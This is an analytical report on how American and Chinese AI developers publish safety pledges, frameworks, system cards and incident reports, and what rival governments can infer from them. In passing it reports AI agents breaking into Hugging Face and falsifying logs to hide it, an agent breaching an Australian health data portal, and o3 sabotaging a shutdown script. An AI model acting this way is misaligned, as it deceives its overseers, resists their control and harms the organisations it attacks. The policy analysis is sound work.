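# What American and Chinese AI developers publish about safety, and what each country can learn from it

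## What do AI developers publish about safety, and why would a foreign government read it?

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Since about 2023, such developers have published documents about the severe harm their models might do, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or by acting outside their operators' control. The leading American developers publish the most. The leading Chinese companies have signed safety pledges, but as of mid-2026 three of the best known had published no safety policy of their own. The most complete Chinese safety policy came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution.

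That gap may reflect a gap in safety work, but it doesn't have to. A company can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results, or publish an impressive policy and do little to carry it out. A reader abroad usually sees only what the company publishes.

### Four kinds of document

A pledge is a promise that many firms make together. For example, 16 companies initially signed the Seoul commitments at a summit in May 2024, promising to publish policies on severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a different set, the AIIA commitments. A pledge shows which firms are willing to make a given promise in public. Its wording tends to be general because it has to suit every signatory, and it doesn't describe how any particular model behaves.

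A safety framework is a firm's policy on which severe risks it tests for, which results it counts as dangerous, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include both companies. By June 2025, more than a dozen other firms had followed. Every Forum member's framework covers at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or speed up their own development.

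The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer first defines a capability threshold, which is an ability that would worry it, such as guiding a person with modest skills through making a known chemical weapons agent. It then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm. If the model falls short of the threshold, no extra safeguards are required under that rule. If the model reaches it, the developer must decide whether the model would be acceptable to release, or to train further, with added safeguards in place. If not, the developer is supposed to pause or restrict the work. Developers set these rules early, when the dangerous ability may not exist yet, because a firm with a finished product and a launch date is poorly placed to write them.

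So a foreign government can learn from a framework what a firm intends to do if its model turns out to be dangerous, though less exactly than the word "threshold" suggests. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from records of how components fail. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that when developers do give numbers, these often come from consulting experts. Comparing an American threshold with a Chinese one therefore mostly means comparing verbal descriptions.

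A system card (some developers say "model card") is a report that a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the safety tests, their results and the safeguards applied. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023, an early example, reported that an outside group had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and had found it ineffective at this. It also said that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and had not had the final version. A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not do enough to draw the ability out, and readers need details like these to judge which.

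Firms state their intentions in pledges and frameworks and report test results in system cards. A system card records what the developer found in one model, with a particular set of tests, before a particular date. Readers cannot use it to judge the next model, and the developer has usually chosen the tests.

The remaining kind, the incident report, describes something that went wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, drawing on Reuters reporting, recounts that during a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation. Readers use such reports to learn how the safeguards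 failed and what the firm did next. Test results are a poor substitute because the most instructive failures are ones the testers had not thought to look for.

### Published or filed, volunteered or required

Much of the safety information that developers disclose never reaches the public. In a regulatory filing, a developer gives a government body information that neither publishes in full. China's internet regulator, for example, requires a security assessment and a filing for many public generative AI services. If a foreign reader finds nothing about safety on a Chinese company's website, they can infer little from that about what the company has told the regulator.

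Part of the American record is also hidden, and that part has been growing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies that would have to run US-China talks, describes agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, evaluate advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Since April 2024 the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so that agencies can measure a model's cyber abilities against a classified benchmark. The benchmark is classified because a public threshold for dangerous cyber ability could reveal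 something about the government's own cyber operations. In the same month, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports.

All of those American arrangements are voluntary, so a firm may give a government information in private without being required to. A law can also require firms to publish information. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers both to publish a framework and to report critical safety incidents to a state office.

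Readers can infer different things from voluntary and legally required disclosures. If a firm volunteers a detailed system card, that is some evidence of its priorities, though it may also reflect pressure from customers or investors. If a law requires the card, readers learn less about the firm's willingness to publish but perhaps have more reason to trust the contents, provided that the law punishes false statements and somebody enforces it. A firm can also withdraw or rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. If an American company publishes under one set of rules and a Chinese company files under another, scoring each by its number of public pages would obscure these differences.

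### Why a rival state reads them

A government wants to know how capable the other side's models are. Advertising and general benchmarks give a poor picture, since few benchmarks measure the abilities that a security ministry cares about. A system card may include those measurements. For example, a test of whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a computer network is a safety test, but the result is also information about a possible weapon. Developers and governments therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some results, so a test may have been run even if no result was published.

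A foreign government also has reason to read safety publications because another country's models could endanger its own. A model that escapes its operators' control in one country can do damage in another; VOA also reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Whatever officials in Beijing think of American policy, they have reason to care whether an American firm tests for this sort of behaviour, and officials in Washington have the same reason to care about Chinese firms. Nor does either government want the other country's models to help a third party with a nuclear or biological weapon.

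The hardest thing to find out is whether the other country would match any restraint, partly because safety frameworks can tie a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways for a developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. It can set a fixed standard, which is clear but could put it at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Or it can consider only how much risk its own model adds to what is already available. This lets the standard change with circumstances, but the Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each developer adds a little to a baseline that others have already raised. Under the second approach, rivals' conduct directly affects how much risk a developer accepts. If American developers believe that Chinese firms do no serious testing, they have an argument for relaxing their own safeguards, even if the belief is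 false. The same applies to Chinese developers reading about American ones.

It is unclear whether anyone in either government is equipped to do this reading. Asia Society argues that in both countries, authority and the skills to evaluate a model often belong to different people. An official may therefore take a long system card as proof of safety, or as an admission of danger, without being able to judge the tests in it.

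The two governments have begun to talk about AI again. Their previous official dialogue on it took place in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap of more than two years remarkable. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to China's foreign ministry in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round had taken place by 24 September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are worded almost identically, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence"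 where Beijing writes "AI". The announcements don't specify which incidents would count or what each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Developers' frameworks and system cards cover the same subject. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, and on 20 November Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according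 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### When a statement is good evidence

Why should either side believe what the other publishes? The standard answer in economics and political science is that a statement is good evidence when it would be difficult or damaging to make falsely. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In Spence's example, a degree can be evidence of a worker's ability, even if the worker learned nothing useful, so long as weaker workers find the degree harder to get. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways for a government to make its statements credible. It can do something expensive up front, such as moving troops, or it can arrange to be punished later if it breaks its word, for instance by committing itself in front of its own voters.

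A developer that delays a release to let outsiders test the model gives something up immediately. One that publishes a precise threshold can be held to it later if its staff, customers or critics can see the test results and have some way to punish the firm. Signing a vague pledge involves little immediate sacrifice or later risk. An admission of failure is often more credible than a claim of success, since a firm has little reason to invent a failure. But a developer's warning that its model is dangerously capable is harder to trust, because it can also serve as advertising.

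A statement is also more believable when someone else can check it. When a developer releases a model with open weights (trained parameters that anyone can download), outsiders with the hardware to run it can repeat many of the developer's tests. An incident report is easier to trust when the victim or an independent investigator has also published an account.

By contrast, an outsider has almost no way to tell whether Trump and Xi mean a commitment reported from their Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep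 humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The same reasoning applies to silence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks a given firm is equally likely to be careful or careless about severe risks. If nine in ten firms of either sort would sign a pledge, a signature should leave the reader's estimate that the firm is careful at 50%. Now suppose that half of careful firms publish detailed test results, but only one in twenty careless firms does. A careful firm is then ten times as likely to publish, so if the firm publishes, the reader should raise the estimate to about 91%. If the firm publishes nothing, the reader should lower it to about 34%.

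In another country, with different laws and habits, perhaps only one careful firm in ten publishes such results, and one careless firm in a hundred. A careful firm is still ten times as likely to publish, so a published report still raises the reader's estimate to 91%, but silence now barely lowers it, to about 48%. To interpret a Chinese company's silence, a reader therefore needs to know how often careful Chinese companies publish, and can't learn that from the company's own website.

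## What did American and Chinese developers promise in 2024 and 2025?

Developers in both countries signed safety pledges in 2024. The Seoul commitments and China's AIIA commitments are similar enough to compare clause by clause, but only the Seoul commitments require signatories to publish a safety framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese pledge, so neither breaks a promise by having no published framework. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, signed both, so it is committed to publishing one.

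### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It has a preamble and eight numbered clauses. In the preamble, the companies promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Neither pledge contains any other deadline.

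The first four clauses cover what the framework should contain, in roughly the order in which a developer would use it:

- Under clause I, the developer assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Under clause II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them.
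- Under clause III, it describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds.
- Under clause IV, it sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may go on developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Clause IV is the strongest promise in either pledge, though each company largely decides when it applies. The company picks its own thresholds, tests its own model and judges how much risk remains after safeguards. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they also limited the clauses to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company with less advanced models could argue that the clauses don't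 cover them.

In clause VII, companies promise to be open about how they carry out the other commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are based, which for Zhipu is China's. A Chinese signatory could therefore honour much of clause VII through private reports to the Chinese government that American readers would never see. It would still have to publish a framework to meet its separate promise to do so.

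### The AIIA commitments

Seventeen Chinese firms endorsed the AIIA commitments on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, which later co-published the Shanghai framework. The AIIA is an industry alliance with close ties to a think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

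AGORA's English text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has six commitments. The signatories promise to set up safety teams under a designated leader and to have specialists red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) before each release or update. They promise to protect training data against poisoning, where someone tampers with the data to corrupt the model, and to encrypt the data they handle in operation. They also promise to run penetration tests on their infrastructure, explain clearly what their models can and can't do, and research frontier safety.

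| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Designate a leader and set up specialist teams |
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for intolerable severe risk, and explain them | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| When a model exceeds the limit | Follow a set process; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Have processes for mitigating risk; no promise to halt |
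| Testing | Assess risk before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; red-team for severe threats | Red-team before release or update |
| Data | No separate clause | Detect poisoning, encrypt data, control access |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights; guard against insiders | Run penetration tests; prepare for security incidents |
| Open source | No specific promise | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
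| Transparency | Publish a framework; report capabilities and limits; explain the role of outsiders | Disclose governance measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
| Research | Study societal risks | Study risks in agents and robotics; share findings |

Some of the commitments are nearly the same. Both groups promise to tell the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The list of good practices in the Seoul preamble and the last AIIA commitment end with nearly the same promise, to use AI on the world's greatest challenges. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks it likely that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, and the overlap makes that plausible.

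The two countries' commitments differ on thresholds. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the "baseline" in the first commitment, which each company defines for itself. Companies do not have to say what their baseline measures or how they chose it, and the commitment does not specify what happens if a model fails to meet it. A company could keep the promise with a baseline of "no illegal content".

Judging from the texts, the two groups also test for different things. Seoul signatories promise to look for severe risks but don't name any, so each developer decides whether that means biological weapons, cyberattacks or something else. AIIA signatories give priority to testing a large model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Those tests would matter to a hospital or a bank, but they would not show whether the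 model could help someone make a pathogen.

The Chinese firms promised more on data, infrastructure and open source. The Seoul text has a good deal about protecting unreleased weights from theft, but nothing specific about what a developer should do before releasing its weights openly. Singer points out that Chinese models are especially competitive in open source, so the AIIA signatories were right to address it. But they didn't say what would count as an appropriate measure, which is the main question for a model that anyone can download and alter.

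### Who signed, and who delivered

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 Seoul signatories. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies about joining before the summit. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no update after 7 February.

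All three had already signed the AIIA commitments, as had most of the better-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and a subsidiary of ByteDance. Singer ranked the start-up Moonshot's reasoning model alongside DeepSeek's in early 2025, but Moonshot was not among the first 17 signatories. The list had grown to 22 by January 2026, according to CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026).

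METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories as having published a framework by December 2025. They include nine of the 11 American signatories, none of the three Chinese ones, and three of the six from other countries. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung were among those that had not published one. If nationality made no difference, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of the three Chinese firms had published. Their absence is therefore probably not a coincidence, but three companies are too few to judge a whole industry.

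One source disagrees with METR about Zhipu (Z.ai). *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Z.ai as having published a framework and begun to implement it. The table doesn't identify the document, whereas METR names each framework it counts. The institute also relied on at least some companies' own survey answers to judge implementation. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025), by three researchers on Chinese AI policy, also reports that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. METR's count seems safer to use unless someone can identify the Z.ai document.

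A published framework may not include everything the Seoul signatories promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A framework without capability thresholds might still comply, since the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have not published the frameworks they publicly promised to release by a set date, which suggests that they gave the promise little weight, whatever testing they do in private.

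Chinese officials may not see the omission as a failure. CAICT sums up the Seoul commitments as a promise to develop and deploy AI responsibly and to complete specified tests before release. The summary leaves out the thresholds, the promise to halt and the duty to publish a framework, the same parts that the AIIA text lacks. Anyone who knew the Seoul commitments only from this summary would think the two pledges were much the same.

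### The July 2025 text and the bodies behind it

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT released an expanded pledge, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It is a list of seven commitments rather than a safety framework like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It contains no thresholds and doesn't describe any one developer's policy. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reprints the Chinese and English versions along with CAICT's announcement.

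The first five commitments barely differ from those of December 2024. The seventh is new, and commits supporters to take part in international discussions of AI safety, exchange methods for assessing and preventing risk, and help close the global gap in access to AI. The sixth, on frontier research, changed more than the announcement suggests. It is now stronger on misuse, with a promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. But the December version also had signatories study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied intelligence (AI that operates robots and other machines), and the new text omits that phrase, which makes it weaker on loss of control.

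The pledge doesn't define a high-risk scenario either. At the session where CAICT presented it, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The drafters may well have had these weapons in mind, but the text doesn't mention them.

Yu Xiaohui, who is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, presented the pledge. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another think tank under the industry ministry, joined him. They launched it as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that Chinese institutions set up in February 2025 and describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere.

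The three bodies have different roles. The AIIA brings companies together, and its pledges are promises by companies. CAICT provides the AIIA's secretariat, writes standards and evaluates models. CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that CnAISDA doesn't appear equipped to test frontier models itself, though some of its members do, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer, Elmgren and Guest also wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official from China's main economic planning agency has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but their exact relationship remains unclear.

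AIIA's link to the industry ministry gives its pledges more weight than their lack of penalties suggests. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and a joint industry pledge, which became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The vaguely worded AIIA commitments could likewise develop into binding rules, or they could stay vague.

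### Did DeepSeek stay out of a second round?

The researchers writing in AI Frontiers treated the July pledge as a second round of commitments and said that DeepSeek and other important companies were conspicuously absent from it. A reply to the article objected that the July pledge was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies would not have signed it. It added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out their first-round commitments.

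CAICT's publications support parts of both accounts. The announcement in Secrss contains no list of companies, whereas the December text ends with one. The July sponsors call themselves members of CnAISDA, and Concordia AI's list of CnAISDA's founding members includes universities, research institutes, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, but no commercial developers. If CAICT never invited companies to sign in July, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that it declined. However, CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to carry out the new text. This may refer to the companies that signed in December, or to companies on a further list that CAICT did not print.

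The July text consists of promises in the first person plural, much like the December one, so "work plan" isn't a good description of it either. CAICT's plans for future work appear in the accompanying announcement, where it says it will use disclosure, testing and verification to put the commitments into practice.

The reply's account of the disclosures is better supported. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed their practices in July 2025 under six headings, which match the six AIIA commitments in order: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. Only 17 companies signed at first, so at least one of the 18 must have joined later. CAICT doesn't name the companies, so the reply is the only source for the claim that DeepSeek took part.

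CAICT had been asking for this material for months. According to Concordia AI, it asked signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references.

It is less clear whether the companies supplied anything like an American framework, but the examples of company practice elsewhere in CAICT's report suggest they did not. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risk. Alibaba has compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property at every stage of a product's life. But CAICT's example of a developer deciding how much frontier risk to accept is OpenAI. CAICT may have chosen not to use a Chinese example, but it had just collected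 18 Chinese disclosures and wanted to show them off, so it would probably have used one of those if it could.

DeepSeek's absence from the July announcement is therefore poor evidence that it refused anything. The 18 disclosures are better evidence that Chinese firms followed up on their pledge, mostly through teams, procedures and data protection. CAICT doesn't mention a threshold in its account of them.

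### Safety, security and *anquan*

This comparison depends on both sides meaning the same thing by "safety", which is uncertain because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The first commitment of July 2025 calls for an *anquan* team, translated in the English version as "security and safety teams". The December 2024 English version had only "safety teams".

Chinese officials and scholars use the word broadly. When the Politburo discussed national security in February 2025, it placed AI risks under "public security", alongside natural disasters, cyberattacks and unsafe food and medicine, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. The same newsletter describes an essay from a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. The essay lists deepfakes, cyberattacks and the possibility that China might develop AI more slowly than other countries as security risks.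 An American developer would not list falling behind other countries in a safety framework, although some American politicians might.

A month after the AIIA commitments came out, Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that leading developers in the two countries had reached a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards. He cited their shared promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams. He conceded that red lines were central to the Seoul commitments but not to the Chinese ones. He suggested that China wanted AI to drive growth and that red lines might have looked too restrictive so soon after its crackdown on technology companies. He also argued that China often starts a domestic version of an international effort shortly before joining that effort. In 2023, for instance, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led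 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI signed ten days after his article appeared, but they did not publish frameworks.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, called the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". He bases this on what Chinese companies test for when they red-team a model. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released a national standard for generative AI services, and 10 of the 17 original AIIA signatories had input into it. Developers must test for 31 risks, and the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. In sample questions from a body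 that helped draft the standard, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Colville infers that the signatories probably understood "safety and security" in their own pledge the same way, with political security first.

He also asked some chatbots in English to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's recommended some, including official initiatives. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

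Colville's examples show that companies apply political controls to their models, and anyone reading a Chinese safety claim should know this. But a company can test for both forbidden opinions and cyberattack skills, and Colville acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that companies have internal benchmarks. A written standard also doesn't show how companies behave. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, comes with a warning that competition among Chinese developers may make the stricter measures hard to enforce.

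CAICT's own work uses both meanings. Its newest long report on AI safety lists "alignment resistance" among the frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT's January 2026 report discusses an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model got around or sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, a behaviour that worries American safety researchers. But the same report describes the AIIA's own benchmark as covering content, data security and ethics. For tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it cites the Frontier Model Forum and METR.

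The promises resemble each other, as Singer says, but Colville is right that the similarity doesn't show what the companies test for. A Chinese developer that says it has red-teamed a model has probably asked it thousands of questions. Outsiders would have to see those questions to know whether any concerned pathogens or power grids, and neither pledge requires companies to publish them.

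## What do American frameworks and system cards contain?

American frameworks mostly follow the same procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a good first example because it covers every stage in about 20 pages. OpenAI wrote it to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

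The procedure has seven steps:

1. OpenAI chooses which risks to cover. It calls them "systemic risks" and defines them as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. They include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI lists four kinds: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.
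2. It defines thresholds, which it calls tiers. In biology and chemistry, a Tier 2 model gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, produce a biological one without human intervention.
3. It tests the model before release, using tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold.
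4. It compares the results with the threshold. A low score can help to rule a tier out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence such as expert red-teaming and tests by third parties, and then makes a "holistic judgment".
5. It applies safeguards suited to the model's abilities and the way it plans to release it.
6. It decides on release. If too much risk remains, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it writes down why, and what might make that reasoning fail.
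7. It documents the results in a report on the model and publishes details in a system card or elsewhere. Every six months, it decides whether the report on its most capable models needs an update.

Much of the precision is lost between the first step and the third. Nobody can test whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths, so OpenAI has to imagine how a disaster might happen, work out what abilities the model would need, and find a test that roughly measures them. The figures determine which harms the policy covers, but not what test score is dangerous.

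OpenAI partly makes up for this with caution. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to make it do more. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it treated the model as if it had.

OpenAI's framework is much less developed for some risks than for others. It has no tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so foreign readers will probably find less public information about testing models for nuclear risks than for biological ones.

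OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses much of the same wording. Its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, for example, is nearly identical to Tier 3 in the new framework. But the new framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal use only in some cases, so the older one is still needed to understand how OpenAI would handle a dangerous model internally. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

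### How five developers compare

The table below combines METR's December 2025 comparison with later documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Misalignment" means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

| Developer | Policy | Severe risks covered | How it states thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misalignment | Mostly abilities described in words |
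| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement. The newer document adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control | Abilities described in words, on two levels in the older document and up to three in the newer |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Abilities described in words, with lower warning levels in some areas |
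| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat scenario |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | Misuse, including for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons; loss of control | Largely scores on benchmarks |

Even the verbal thresholds differ in how specific they are. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first level for CBRN weapons if its help to groups with low to medium resources results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". In one of Meta's scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex biological laboratory procedures. A tester could more easily design an experiment for Meta's scenario. But if a rival's model already makes an attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't "uniquely" enable it.

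xAI relies on numbers more than most, but its framework is the thinnest of the five. METR looks for nine common elements in each policy, and found all nine in those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In xAI's it did not find conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, or a timetable for testing. xAI also describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". A numerical threshold is worth little on those terms, because a developer that tests late or without much effort can get a safe score from a dangerous model. METR's comparison is now a year old, so xAI may have filled some of these gaps since.

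The companies decide whether their own models are safe enough, though outsiders may advise them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI writes only that the advisory group and the committee "may" look at the decisions, so it's hard to tell how often they do.

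Google DeepMind requires a "safety case review" before it launches a model that has reached one of its critical levels, in which staff must show in detail how they have reduced the risks to a manageable level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It doesn't specify who approves the result.

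Anthropic has some of the most detailed provisions for outside review among these firms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on how to choose external reviewers, what access to give them and what their reviews should contain. OpenAI, by contrast, writes in its May framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

Anthropic changes its policy often. It lists four versions between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect on 8 July. In these versions it revised its thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, so anyone comparing two of its system cards needs to check which version applied to each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the February rewrite weakened the original commitment to pause if safeguards fell short. Even so, Anthropic chose in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according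 to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

The new policy includes a public list of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished on 6 October 2026, ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027. Outsiders can track a goal like this more easily than a general promise to do research, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

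Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a second framework written for legal compliance. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls it a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Calvin's complaint alongside a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A reader who finds only the compliance document from either company may get a misleading idea of what that company has promised.

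### From policy to decision: GPT-6 Astra

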